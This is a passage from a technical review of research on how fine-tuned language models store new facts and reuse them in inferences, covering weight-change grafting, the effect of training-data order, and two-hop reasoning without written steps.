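Researchers who combine fine-tuned models by adding weight changes call this task arithmetic. Its usual aim is to give one model several separate skills. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, describe the ideal case as one where the combined model's output on one task's data depends only on that task's weight change. They analyse it with a linear approximation,

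f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀),

where f is the model's output on input x, θ₀ is the pretrained weights and τ is a weight change. In this approximation the effects of several changes simply add up, and the ideal case requires that τᵀ∇f be 0 on the data of every other task.

The graft needs this kind of independence on "dax" prompts, where the transplanted change must not affect Grace Miller's new city. On "zong" prompts, the change must interact with the new facts. Training on those facts involves no animals, so it cannot by itself make the model favour "penguin" for Grace Miller. The transplanted change can't either, because it comes from data that place her in Tokyo. If the two effects merely added up, the counterfactual implications would stay near chance.

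The fall to 1.13 must therefore come from an interaction, in which the transplanted circuitry acts on what the new facts add to the residual stream. This interaction corresponds to the product Δw·Δd in the chain of multiplications. It is the experiment's best evidence for extraction, and it doesn't depend on any gradient estimate. The general success of task arithmetic gives little reason to expect such a transplant to work, because the transplant relies on weight changes interacting, which most work on task arithmetic tries to prevent.

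A graft may still interfere with the facts learned in fine-tuning. *Model Merging* (2026), a survey of methods for combining models, reports that the independence task arithmetic relies on is absent in randomly initialized networks and emerges with large-scale pretraining, but that ordinary fine-tuning tends to disturb it. In Gemma, at the highest learning rate and 8 epochs, the graft worsens the mean rank of the new facts from 0.72 to 7.3. A graft in such a setting may fail because it damaged the stored facts, so its failure does not show that the second phase built no circuitry.

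### The same arithmetic with documents and tools

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, used the same formula for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on one set of documents, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to train it to answer questions about them without seeing the text. They added the weight change from this second phase to a copy that had learned other documents. Accuracy on questions about a single new passage rose from 39.7% to 56.9%. In another test, adding a weight change learned from film-related software tools raised the average success rate on 20 other categories of tools from 21.9% to 32.2%.

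These tasks are much more varied than naming an animal, so the approach is not confined to invented relations. But the evidence for extraction is weaker than in OLMo, because the second phase may also teach the model how to approach such questions in general, and there are no answers like "tiger" and "penguin" to distinguish that effect from reading the new facts.

Tang and colleagues found signs that their weight change can become tied to its source documents. Doubling the number of source documents in a single round of training lowered accuracy on single passages from 50.8% to 49.9%. Two rounds on different documents, with the same total data and training, raised it to 56.9%. In the second round the model has to apply the skill to new facts, which should make answers memorized in the first round less useful. Changing the facts partway through the second phase might also reduce the share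 of "tiger" answers in Feng and colleagues' grafts.

They also compared different moments for adding the weight change, using questions about ten long documents:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learn the new documents, no transfer | 32.9% |
| Learn the new documents, then add the weight change | 44.6% |
| Add the weight change, then learn the new documents | 36.5% |
| Fine-tune the source model itself on the new documents | 30.3% |

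A graft corresponds to the second row of the table, but a pretrained model that learns about John Doe corresponds to the last two, because its circuitry is already there when fine-tuning begins. Tang and colleagues suggest that later fine-tuning disturbs the skill. Their fine-tuning was much heavier than a few passes through 20 sentences, and OLMo did generalize to new people after learning their cities last. Even so, the table suggests that a successful graft does not guarantee that circuitry will survive ordinary training on new facts.

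### Weight changes that do not fit together

Adding two weight changes fails when neither has adapted to the other. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, studied adapters, which are small low-rank weight changes that users can share and combine. One adapter held facts about who is married to whom, and another about where those spouses live. Combining the two gave less than 10% accuracy on questions about where a person's spouse lives, in models with 3 to 70 billion weights.

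They also proved that, in a simplified one-layer transformer, adding two such adapters cannot produce the right two-step answer. Each adapter responds to its own kind of prompt, much like the product a·bᵀ in the simplified training step. A two-step prompt partly triggers both, and the output mixes the two stored answers. With only one layer, neither adapter can use what the other retrieves.

These adapters resemble the control graft, since each comes from training that never involved the other's facts. The resemblance is loose, because the implications in the control leave out the city, while each adapter here stores one complete step. But in both cases the weight changes were learned separately, so training did not push one to use what the other stores. In the successful OLMo graft, by contrast, the weight change comes from a model that already held facts of the same kind.

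How a fact enters the weights may matter too. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) examines adapters generated by a second network. On two-step questions, the base model combined its own knowledge poorly with knowledge in these adapters, whichever supplied the first step, although it combined its own knowledge well with facts in the prompt. When the adapter held the second step, the model usually retrieved the right intermediate entity but then failed to continue. Possibly the generated weights let the model answer direct questions without storing the facts in a place or form that its existing circuitry can use. In Feng and colleagues' grafts, the same training procedure wrote both the original and the counterfactual facts into copies of one model, so the transplanted circuitry is much more likely to be able to use them.

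## What other training studies say about order

In the data-order experiment, OLMo learned one-line facts about a single made-up relation. Other researchers have taught models invented biographies or new documents, trained them on questions about some of these, and tested them with questions about the rest. Their results can be used to check the claim that facts should come before their uses in training.

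In these studies, using a fact is simpler than drawing an implication from it. After training on "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ", a model has to answer "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", which takes no second step like the one from Tokyo to Japanese. But the model still has to retrieve the stored fact from a prompt worded differently. If Feng, Russell and Steinhardt are right, it should learn to do this from questions about facts it already knows, and then do it for other facts.

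The timing of the tested facts also matters. A pretrained model learns John Doe's city after the circuitry exists, but in most of these studies, the model learns all the facts, including the tested ones, before it trains on any question.

### Stored facts that questions cannot reach

*Physics of Language Models* reports the clearest failure. Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and wrote one six-sentence biography per person, always with the attributes in the same order. They trained a GPT-2-style model from random weights on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had memorized the biographies and could answer the questions it had trained on, but it scored 9.7% on the other people. More than half of that score was from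 birth dates, which come right after the name in each biography. The model got 33% of those right.

The facts came first here, so the right order is not sufficient. Accuracy depended on how varied the biographies were:

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| The same sentences in one random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
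| Five wordings in the fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a nearly linear classifier to predict each attribute from the model's vectors at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier predicted the employer correctly only 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned which employer follows a given combination of birth date, birthplace and university. When the model had trained on five wordings of each biography, with the sentences shuffled, the classifier predicted nearly every attribute correctly before the biography had mentioned any of them.

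In the simplified training step that adds a·bᵀ to a component's weights, the input b would contain the whole preceding biography. A question contains only the name, so it produces a different input and the stored change has little effect. A sentence like "Grace Miller dax Tokyo" can't fail this way, because only the name and the relation come before the city. The hypothesis applies only if the name is enough to retrieve the fact. Mehri and Schütze use the term "inert" for facts that a model can recall but not build on.

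When only some of the invented people had varied biographies, accuracy also rose significantly for those who had just one biography. This suggests why a single sentence about John Doe can be enough. Ordinary pretraining text describes many people in many wordings, and training on it may teach a model to attach new facts to names.

Pretraining doesn't remove the problem. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) trained three pretrained models with about 3 to 4 billion weights on similar biographies of 10,000 people. They trained the models either on all the biographies and then on questions about half of the people, or on the biographies and questions shuffled together. Both methods stored the facts, but mixing scored more than 38 points higher on questions about the other half. Allen-Zhu and Li had seen the same contrast in models trained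 from random weights, where mixing raised accuracy to 86.6% with one biography per person.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues compared the vectors that a model computes just before it retrieves an attribute in the biography and in the question. For a person's occupation, the two vectors were similar enough to support recall in 76% of cases after mixed training, and in 20% after training in two stages. The method itself partly produces this link between similarity and recall, because the researchers measured similarity in a subspace chosen partly to separate successful from failed recall. To test the vectors in a way that avoids this problem, they trained a classifier to read answers from the question vectors and applied it to both kinds of vector. In the two-stage Llama model, most of the facts that the classifier could read from the biography vectors could not be read from the question vectors.

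### Where facts-first training works

If the stored text is simple, a pretrained model can learn the facts first and then learn to use them with very little further training. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 20 epochs on invented pairs, such as a person and her mother, joined by a meaningless placeholder token. They then trained it for one epoch on an ordinary question about 50 of the 100 pairs in each relation. Accuracy over ten new wordings of the question rose from 36% to 76%.

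For one relation, between books and their authors, they also varied how thoroughly the model had memorized the pairs before the questions began:

| Epochs of memorizing | Recall with the placeholder | Accuracy on new wordings after the questions | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 100% | 89% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 100% | 98% | 0.69 |

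Training on the same questions helps much more when the model has stored the facts better, even after recall has reached 100%. The hypothesis predicts this, but there is a simpler explanation: the extra epochs strengthened the tested facts as well as those in the questions, and a weakly stored fact is hard to extract with any circuitry. Separating the two explanations would require training the model to memorize the pairs used for the questions thoroughly and the tested pairs only lightly, or the reverse.

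Training on a single pair with a single question for eight epochs was enough to reach 76% on this relation. One example can hardly build new circuitry, so the training probably taught the model to treat the question like the placeholder, which let it answer using circuitry from pretraining.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, found that the same order worked for a model trained from random weights. They pretrained a two-layer transformer on 256 invented subjects with eight attributes each. The later task was to continue lists like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon", where the model must infer from the examples that the list is about countries. After pretraining, the model could recall the facts in the format used in pretraining, but its accuracy on the lists was near zero. Fine-tuning it on lists that covered half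 of the subjects made it succeed on lists that covered the other half.

Unlike the single biographies, this training text began every sentence with the subject, gave the attributes in random order, and changed the filler words between subject and attribute each time. This is probably why the model could extract these facts but not those in the biographies, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

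Vasudeva and colleagues also analysed an even simpler model with one layer and no MLPs. Fine-tuning leaves the weights that link subjects to their attributes unchanged, but changes another attention head, which has to infer the attribute type by attending to the examples in the list. In the first gradient step, the weights that control where this head attends receive no gradient, because attending to the examples doesn't yet affect its output usefully. In that step, the head's output weights learn which attributes are of the same type, and the attention weights start to change in the next one. Similarly, the conversion d in the chain of multiplications receives no gradient while the stored fact w is 0.

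### How many questions are enough

The coverage condition in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* can be stated numerically. In the paper's simplified pretraining text, a phrase such as "was born in" or "hails from" comes between the subject and the answer, and the model comes to depend on this phrase as a cue. A frequent fact appears with K of the |R| interchangeable phrases, while a rare fact appears with only one.

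Fine-tuning replaces the phrase with a question format. Each question connects the format to the phrases through which the model stored that particular fact. Once enough questions have covered all the phrases, the format can stand in for any of them. Write n for the number of frequent facts in the fine-tuning questions. If n is at least a certain constant times |R|, the error rate on the remaining facts is at most

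|R| · exp(−nK² / (2|R|²)).

With ten phrases, bringing this bound down to 1% takes about 1,380 fine-tuning questions if each fact appeared with one phrase, but about 55 if it appeared with five. (These figures ignore the unspecified constant in the condition on n.) The theorem helps explain why rewording the biographies helped so much.

If instead nK/|R| is below another constant, the error can stay above a fixed level. When |R| is large, there is also a wide range in between where the bound is greater than 1 and so doesn't limit the error.

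A small experiment with Llama 3.2 1B tests Feng and colleagues' hypothesis more directly. The model answered 26.4% of test questions exactly after fine-tuning on questions about the capitals of places people often read about, compared with 20.9% after fine-tuning on questions about obscure places. It presumably knew the first group better before fine-tuning. So models seem to learn more about extraction from questions whose answers they already know, although a 5.5-point gap in one model is modest evidence.

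### Questions before documents

All of these studies put the facts before the questions or mix the two. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that putting the questions first worked better. The study aimed to teach Llama 2 7B the contents of 256 Wikipedia articles, mostly about films from 2023, so that it could answer questions about them. The practice data consisted of other film articles, with about five questions each.

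The usual recipe, which is to train on all the articles and then on the practice questions, gave 30.3% exact answers about the new films. Training on the practice articles and questions together, and only then on the new articles, gave 45.4%. The researchers then fixed the order within the practice phase, where the model met everything three times. In the grouped arrangement, a question's three repetitions all came before, or all after, those of its article. In the interleaved arrangement, the model went through the whole practice set three times:

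| Practice phase | Questions before their article | Questions after their article |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped | 38.2% | 27.2% |
| Interleaved | 45.9% | 43.2% |

With no practice phase, the score was 27.6%. Articles followed by their questions therefore brought no benefit in the grouped arrangement. This looks like a contradiction of Feng and colleagues, whose experiment has a similar design. (The gap between the orders is smaller in the interleaved arrangement, as one would expect, since after the first pass every question has come both before and after its article.)

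A question paired with its answer states a fact. A model that trains on "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?" and the answer "Jennifer Lame" learns who edited the film without any article. When it later reaches the sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" in an article, it can use this knowledge to predict the name. Jiang and colleagues give a similar explanation. In their better order, the model first sees the simple statement of the fact and then the article, where it can use that fact.

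The chain of multiplications can be adapted to this case. (The adaptation is again only an illustration and comes from neither paper.) Let w be the knowledge of a film's editor that the model draws on when it answers a question, so the output for the question is w. Let the output for the name in the article be

R = c·w + n,

where c is a link, shared by all articles, from that knowledge to the article's text, and n is an association with the words of this particular article. Training on an article pushes c in proportion to w. If the model has learned the questions about four films first, w is 1 for each, and c rises to 0.8. If the articles come first, w is 0, so c stays at 0 and n does all the work. The questions then raise w but leave c alone.

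Now the model trains on an article about a new film, for which w and n both start at 0. Training changes w in proportion to c. If c is 0, w stays at 0 and the model can't answer the question. If c is held at 0.8, w rises to about 0.49.

So the two results can follow from the same rule, that a model learns a shared link only when what the link connects to is already in place, though the links have different functions. When facts come first, OLMo learns to read a stored fact for a new purpose. When questions come first, Llama learns to write information from an article to the place it will later read from to answer questions.

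A writing link of this kind may also have caused the generalization that remained in OLMo's implications-first model, if that model learned to derive cities from animals. It would have had to learn 20 separate conversions, whereas a question and an article contain the same name. This difference could explain why the effect was small in OLMo and large here.

Mixed training also seems to involve such a link. In Allen-Zhu and Li's runs, the model first learned the answers to the training questions, then the biographies of the people those questions were about. It later memorized the biographies of the other half of the people, and finally became able to answer questions about them. Raising the share of questions in the mix improved the result.

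The writing link doesn't explain everything Jiang and colleagues found. When practice consisted of questions without their articles, the 7B model barely gained (27.6% to 28.6%), but Llama 2 70B went from 41.7% to 49.7%. These questions had no articles to connect with, so the larger model must have learned something more general, perhaps what sort of detail people ask about. The order can also fail because the model loses what it learned from the questions before it reaches the articles, and so can't use that knowledge to build the link. When the model trained on all the practice questions in one phase and all the practice articles in the next, its accuracy on the practice questions fell from almost perfect to 30%, and it scored only 32.5% on new films.

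None of these experiments repeats Feng and colleagues' comparison, in which the later text states a consequence of the fact rather than the fact itself. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of the ordering effect, and in particular none that pretrains a model from scratch on facts and implications in both orders. The study by Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues comes close but has no questions-first condition, and Vasudeva and colleagues always pretrain on the facts. Training a two-layer transformer like theirs in both orders would take little compute.

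### Reading the training order from activations

Even when two facts are equally well trained, a model's activations can show which it learned first. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases and split them into six groups. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on questions and answers about one group after another. Afterward, a linear classifier could use the model's activations to tell aliases in the first group from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases it had not been trained on.

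The researchers then trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six groups shuffled together. The classifier's accuracy fell but was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the groups were mixed from the start, accuracy stayed at 50%. Training order can therefore leave a difference inside the model that persists through many more epochs of training in which all the groups are treated the same. This makes it more plausible that pretraining order has other kinds of lasting effects.

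Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result doesn't show that order affects extraction. All six groups contained the same sort of questions, no group contained implications of another group's facts, and they did not test whether the model reasons better from early or late facts. The signal mostly reflects how recently and how much the model trained on an alias. Another round of training on an old group moved it to the "most recent" end, and training for 15 epochs instead of 5 pushed a group further in that direction. In the "dax" experiment, the new people came last in all three orders, so differences in recency can't explain why the model inferred their animals better in two of the three.

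## When both steps of the inference are new

In the tests about John Doe's language and London's mayor, the model learns one step of the inference in fine-tuning and has already learned the other in pretraining. Suppose instead that it learns both "Grace Miller lives in Tokyo" and "The mayor of Tokyo is Owen Foster" in fine-tuning, and is then asked who the mayor is of the city where Grace Miller lives. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt did not test this case, but their account has implications for it.

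### A prediction derived from the account

The derivation below does not come from their paper. It uses the simplified training step from earlier, in which learning a fact adds a product a·bᵀ to a component's weights. Let a₁·b₁ᵀ be the change for Grace Miller's city, in an early component, and a₂·b₂ᵀ the change for Tokyo's mayor, in a late one. Let z be the vector for Grace Miller in the two-step question, and let the matrix M stand for whatever carries information from her name to the late component. The part of the late component's output that depends on both new facts is

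a₂ · (b₂·Ma₁) · (b₁·z).

The factor b₁·z is large if the model represents Grace Miller in the question much as it did in training, and the first-hop tests suggest that it usually does. The factor b₂·Ma₁ may not be large. Training adjusted a₁ to make "Tokyo" more probable as an answer, whereas b₂ is what the late component received when "Tokyo" was a word in the prompt. Training on these two sentences does nothing to make a₁ and b₂ match. If they don't match, the model can recall each fact perfectly and still fail to combine them.

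When one step is old, pretraining may already have produced the match. Late layers that can map a retrieved representation of Tokyo to Japanese have learned to use that representation. OLMo can often find London's new mayor from Tower Bridge, so its late layers must process the retrieved representation of London similarly to the one produced when a prompt names London.

To combine two facts, the model also needs the first in early layers and the second in late ones. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves OLMo with a good early copy of new facts but a weaker late copy. The account therefore predicts that combining two new facts is harder than combining a new fact with an old one, but not necessarily impossible.

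### Two facts from separate documents

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found a complete failure when both steps were new. They invented 693 chains of three names, such as Russ, who is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the chains, the training data contained both facts and the two-step question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" One version of the answer gave only the city, and another wrote out the intermediate step first. For the other 243 chains, the models trained only on the two separate facts and were tested on the two-step questions. With 30 wordings of each item, the training data came to 68,580 questions and answers.

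The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the separate facts and did well on the two-step questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they scored at chance. The researchers could measure answer probabilities in Llama and Qwen, and both models gave the right answers about the same probability as answers shuffled at random among the questions. A more lenient score, such as the mean rank, would therefore probably not have shown above-chance performance either.

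Balesni and colleagues then tried to make Llama store the facts in the right order. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, then trained all layers on the two-step questions, and went through these stages twice. Performance on the test questions stayed close to chance. They also point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, so accuracy should still be near 50% if order were the only problem.

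This is good evidence that order isn't the only obstacle, but it doesn't quite test the derivation. Llama 3 8B and OLMo both have 32 layers, and in OLMo the second-hop implications depended on the last 8. The intervention prevented those layers from learning the second facts, though the boundary may be elsewhere in Llama. Even if the right layers learn a fact from prompts that contain the word "Hay", the model may not recall it when it has only inferred Hay from Russ.

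The researchers also tried adding a training signal that pushed the vector at layer 10 to represent the spouse whenever the question described her without naming her. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for the test questions, so we can't tell whether the second step would have worked if the first had.

### Facts that share a document or a prompt

Llama did answer some two-step questions when a chain's two facts were next to each other in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model can then learn to predict the city, Showing, directly from Russ, because Russ appears earlier in the text. That would be closer to memorizing the implication than to combining two stored facts. When facts about ten other chains separated the pair, accuracy fell to chance, although the right answers remained somewhat more probable than random ones.

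Llama also had some success without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts, mixed with the facts from ten other chains. Attention heads can then read both facts from the text, so the model doesn't need to retrieve either from its weights.

### One new fact and one old one

In the experiment closest to the original tests, Llama learned the first step in fine-tuning and had to rely on pretraining for the second. Balesni and colleagues made 17 small datasets of about 20 facts each. One fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked the model who created her favourite language, or when it came out. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-step questions without writing out the intermediate step, clearly above chance.

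OLMo did much better than this on the first-hop implications, ranking the right language first for all 20 people. Both tests in effect let the model choose among the answers in the test set, so the scoring is unlikely to explain the gap. The difference may instead come from the questions. There were 63 types, and accuracy varied widely with the kind of entity involved, so going from a city to its language could be an unusually easy second step.

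The researchers conclude that a model can combine two separately learned facts as long as one of them comes from pretraining. Their experiment supports this only when the pretrained fact is the second step, because they didn't test the reverse. The evidence for cases where the second step is new is still Feng and colleagues' test with the mayors.

### Why practice on other chains did not help

Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one old fact made such a difference, and they leave the reason open. They suggest that the failure with two new facts may occur because the form in which a model produces Hay as an answer doesn't suit the lookup that takes Hay as input. This possible mismatch corresponds to the doubtful factor b₂·Ma₁.

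Feng and colleagues' hypothesis about data order can explain both results, if we read it narrowly. Under this hypothesis, circuitry for using a fact forms when a model trains on the fact's implications. In the "dax" experiment, the model had trained on about four implications for every city in the test, so it had practised going from a retrieved Tokyo to the tiger. In pretraining, a model presumably gets similar practice with Scala. But no training question required going from a retrieved Hay to Showing, because the 450 practice chains all went through other people.

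Those chains could have helped only by teaching a general procedure that works for any person in the middle of a chain, but they did little to favor learning one. Each middle person appeared in only one chain, so learning to link Russ directly to Showing was no harder than learning to link a retrieved Hay to Showing. The researchers mention this as a possible weakness of their data.

### Which of the two facts needs practice

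*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial data to separate the two steps. The researchers trained an 8-layer transformer from random weights on 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities. Each fact links one entity to another by one of 200 relations, and the entities and relations are all meaningless symbols. The training data also had 273,600 two-step examples, but the researchers built these from only 95% of the facts. We call those facts practised and the remaining 5%, which the model saw only alone, isolated.

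The test questions all combined facts in new ways, and each of the two facts was either practised or isolated. When both were practised, the model eventually answered every question correctly. When the first fact was isolated and the second practised, it got over 80% right, but only much later in training. When the second fact was isolated, it got almost none right, whether or not the first was practised, although it could recall the isolated facts when asked about them directly.

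So the first fact can be one that the model has never used in an inference, but the second must be one it has already used. In the "dax" experiment, OLMo was tested only on cities that had already appeared in training implications. If OLMo behaved like this small model, it would fail on a 21st city whose animal it had learned separately, because that would be an isolated second fact.

### What the upper layers learn

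Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced the asymmetry to what the upper layers have to do in each kind of example. In a two-step question, the model has worked out the middle entity by layer 5. To test whether the form of the layer-5 vector for that entity depends on the fact it came from, they replaced it with the vector for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, this swap made the model answer wrongly, but later the model mostly still answered correctly. Swaps using vectors from practised facts began to work when the model began to answer questions made of practised facts. Swaps using vectors from isolated facts began to work at about the time the model began to answer questions whose first step was an isolated fact.

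This supports the assumption that a new fact ends up in the same form as older facts with the same answer. Feng and colleagues need this assumption and don't argue for it. But reaching the same form took a very long training run here, and each entity was the answer to about 20 facts.

The second step has to happen in layers 6 to 8, but the isolated facts are not there in usable form. When the model answers a direct question about one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into an output. Two measurements support this. A linear map from the layer 5 vector predicts the final vector almost perfectly for single facts, but considerably worse for two-step questions. Blocking attention to the entity in layers 6 to 8 hardly affects recall of single facts, while blocking attention to the inferred middle entity in those layers reduces two-step accuracy to nearly zero.

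A practised second fact is different because the two-step examples force the upper layers to learn it too.

### Two ways to repair it

If this explanation is right, teaching the upper layers the isolated facts should be enough. To test this, the researchers fed the vectors for an inferred entity and a relation directly into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to give the answer. They alternated this with ordinary training, and no two-step example contained an isolated fact. Accuracy on questions with isolated second facts rose substantially. The form of the input seems to matter as well as the layer. In a variant, the researchers trained the upper four layers on the vectors for the entities' own symbols instead of inferred ones. Accuracy reached almost 100% on questions with an isolated second fact but only about 4% on questions with two isolated facts, and it fell from over 80% to about 6%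 on questions with an isolated first fact.

The other repair changes the architecture. In a looped transformer, the upper four layers use the same weights as the lower four, so the vectors in effect go through one four-layer block twice. A fact that the block learns once is then available for both steps:

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | About 100% | 100% |
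| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Almost 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% | 84% |

(An appendix to the paper gives lower figures for the looped model, 80% with an isolated first fact and 60% with two isolated facts.)

Sharing weights helps only if the second pass receives entities in a form the block can process, and the looped model learns to produce that form. The cosine similarity between its representation of an inferred entity at layer 5 and of the same entity at layer 1, when the prompt names it, is 0.81, compared with about 0 in the standard model. A similar looped model trained on real facts about people from Wikidata, written in natural language, scored 79% with an isolated second fact and 66% with two isolated facts.

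### How this compares with OLMo

OLMo shows a milder version of the same asymmetry. Its ranks were perfect when the first step was new, but its mean rank was 1.80 when the second step was new. A similar repair also helped, as OLMo improved on new second steps when only its late layers could learn the new mayors.

But the small transformer fails almost completely when the second fact is isolated, and OLMo doesn't. London's new mayor was an isolated fact by this definition, since no training sentence used it in an inference. The difference in scoring explains some of this, because a model can have a mean rank of 1.80 without getting many answers exactly right. The length of training may explain more. OLMo learned the mayors in at most 24 weight updates, which changed all the layers at once and left part of each fact in the late ones. The small transformer trained for 3.5 million steps with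 weight decay, which shrinks unneeded weights, so it may have lost any late copies of its isolated facts. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could check whether the small model's late layers contain these facts early in training.

This also helps explain an earlier result from Llama 3 8B. In Zhang, Li and Wu's experiment, the model was far better at combining two new facts when the training text only implied them than when it stated them plainly. To predict the colour of Andoria's capital in one of the indirect passages, the model has to infer the capital and then use it to find the colour, which gives it practice at using the fact that it doesn't get from the plain statements.

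### How late two-step reasoning appears in pretraining

This assumes that pretraining gives a model enough practice with inferences. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, which Allen-Zhu dates to December 2025, suggests that models learn slowly from this practice. He trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of filtered web text. In his two-step test, the prompt gives the birth years of three people and says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

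With no other text in the prompt, every kind of model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within 5 percentage points of chance. Those transformers reached about 50%, but they lost most of their advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text were mixed in. All the models scored at least 99% when asked to find a single birth year in a similar prompt.

The test gives these facts in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to store them in its weights, and failing it doesn't imply failing questions like John Doe's. OLMo is no larger and answered those easily. In both cases, ordinary text seems to teach this kind of inference unevenly and late. Allen-Zhu recommends putting simple two-step examples into the training data well before the trillionth token, so that a model prepares for reasoning while it is still acquiring knowledge. Feng and colleagues' hypothesis supports this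 recommendation, but Allen-Zhu's 64 runs did not test it.

### What larger models can do

Larger models can answer many two-step questions without written reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports accuracies of 61% for DeepSeek V3 and 69% for Kimi K2 on questions such as those asking for the last letter of an Indian state's capital, where the second step is spelling rather than recalling another fact. According to *Think Fast* (2026), state-of-the-art models can reliably track data over five or six hops without writing anything out. The failures of models with 7 or 8 billion weights are therefore a poor guide to what current systems can do.

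But success on questions about real facts is harder to interpret. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name with "United States" so often that it answers correctly without working out the year. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. Balesni and colleagues tested 19 models on real two-step questions and found that they did worse when they answered without written reasoning, though the gap may have been smaller for larger models. They note that memorized answers could explain some of the successes.

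Invented facts avoid this problem, but using them requires fine-tuning the model, which is seldom possible with the strongest systems. GPT-4o, the most capable model that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned on two separate facts, scored at chance. Whether a 2026 model would do better is unknown.

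## Other explanations of the same generalization

Other researchers have also explained why fine-tuned models draw inferences from new facts, but their explanations do not assign storing, querying and processing those facts to separate components. Some are based on the kind of weights that gradient descent favours, others on the form in which a model holds its knowledge or on how training on one fact affects the answer to another question. Several are compatible with extractive structures because they cover parts of the process that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt leave open. The clearest disagreement is about whether the order of the training data should matter.

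### Associations that generalize whether or not they are true

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested whether an association has to make sense for a model to extend it to new people. (Russell is an author of both papers.) They assigned each invented person one of five facts, such as a city, and paired each fact with an implication, such as the language people speak there. The training data included everyone's fact but the implication for only 20% of the people, and they tested the model on the implications for the other 80%.

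In one dataset the pairs were real, like Paris and French. In another, the researchers gave each city a wrong language from the same list. Three more datasets paired countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with music. These are the mean ranks on the test:

| Model | City, real language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, colour | Sport, music |
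|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-9b | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7b | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2-7b | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3-8b | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The ranking covers all ten answers in a dataset, facts as well as implications, so random guessing gives an average rank of 4.5. A model that has learned only that the answer is a colour would put the five colours first and average 2.0, so ranks near 2, such as OLMo's 1.84 for colours, are little evidence of a learned association. Ten of the 20 ranks for the made-up associations are below 1, which is much harder to achieve without having learned the association. Qwen's 4.55 averages three very different runs, with a standard error of 2.33.

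Models often generalize arbitrary associations, though less reliably than real ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that real associations are easier to learn because they agree with what the model learned in pretraining.

They call the false inferences hallucinations. For example, a model might train on facts about several people who live in the same place and program in Java, and then conclude that Raul, who also lives there, programs in Java. The label is debatable, because everyone in the training data who lives there and whose programming language is given uses Java, so the inference is a sensible guess. Mehri and Schütze argue that language models are useful partly because they make inferences that are likely but not certain.

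Feng and colleagues' account gives no reason to expect anything different. In the "dax" experiment, only the training data connected Tokyo with tigers, but OLMo still applied the association to new people.

### Why a one-layer model can do it

To explain these results, Huang and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single attention head and no MLPs. Its input is a person and a relation, such as "speaks", followed by a marker for the end of the input. If the head attends equally to the person and the relation, the model's score for an answer is

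W(answer, person) + W(answer, relation),

where W is a matrix with a row for each answer and a column for each person and relation. The column for "speaks" makes languages more probable than cities, and the person's column has to pick out the right language.

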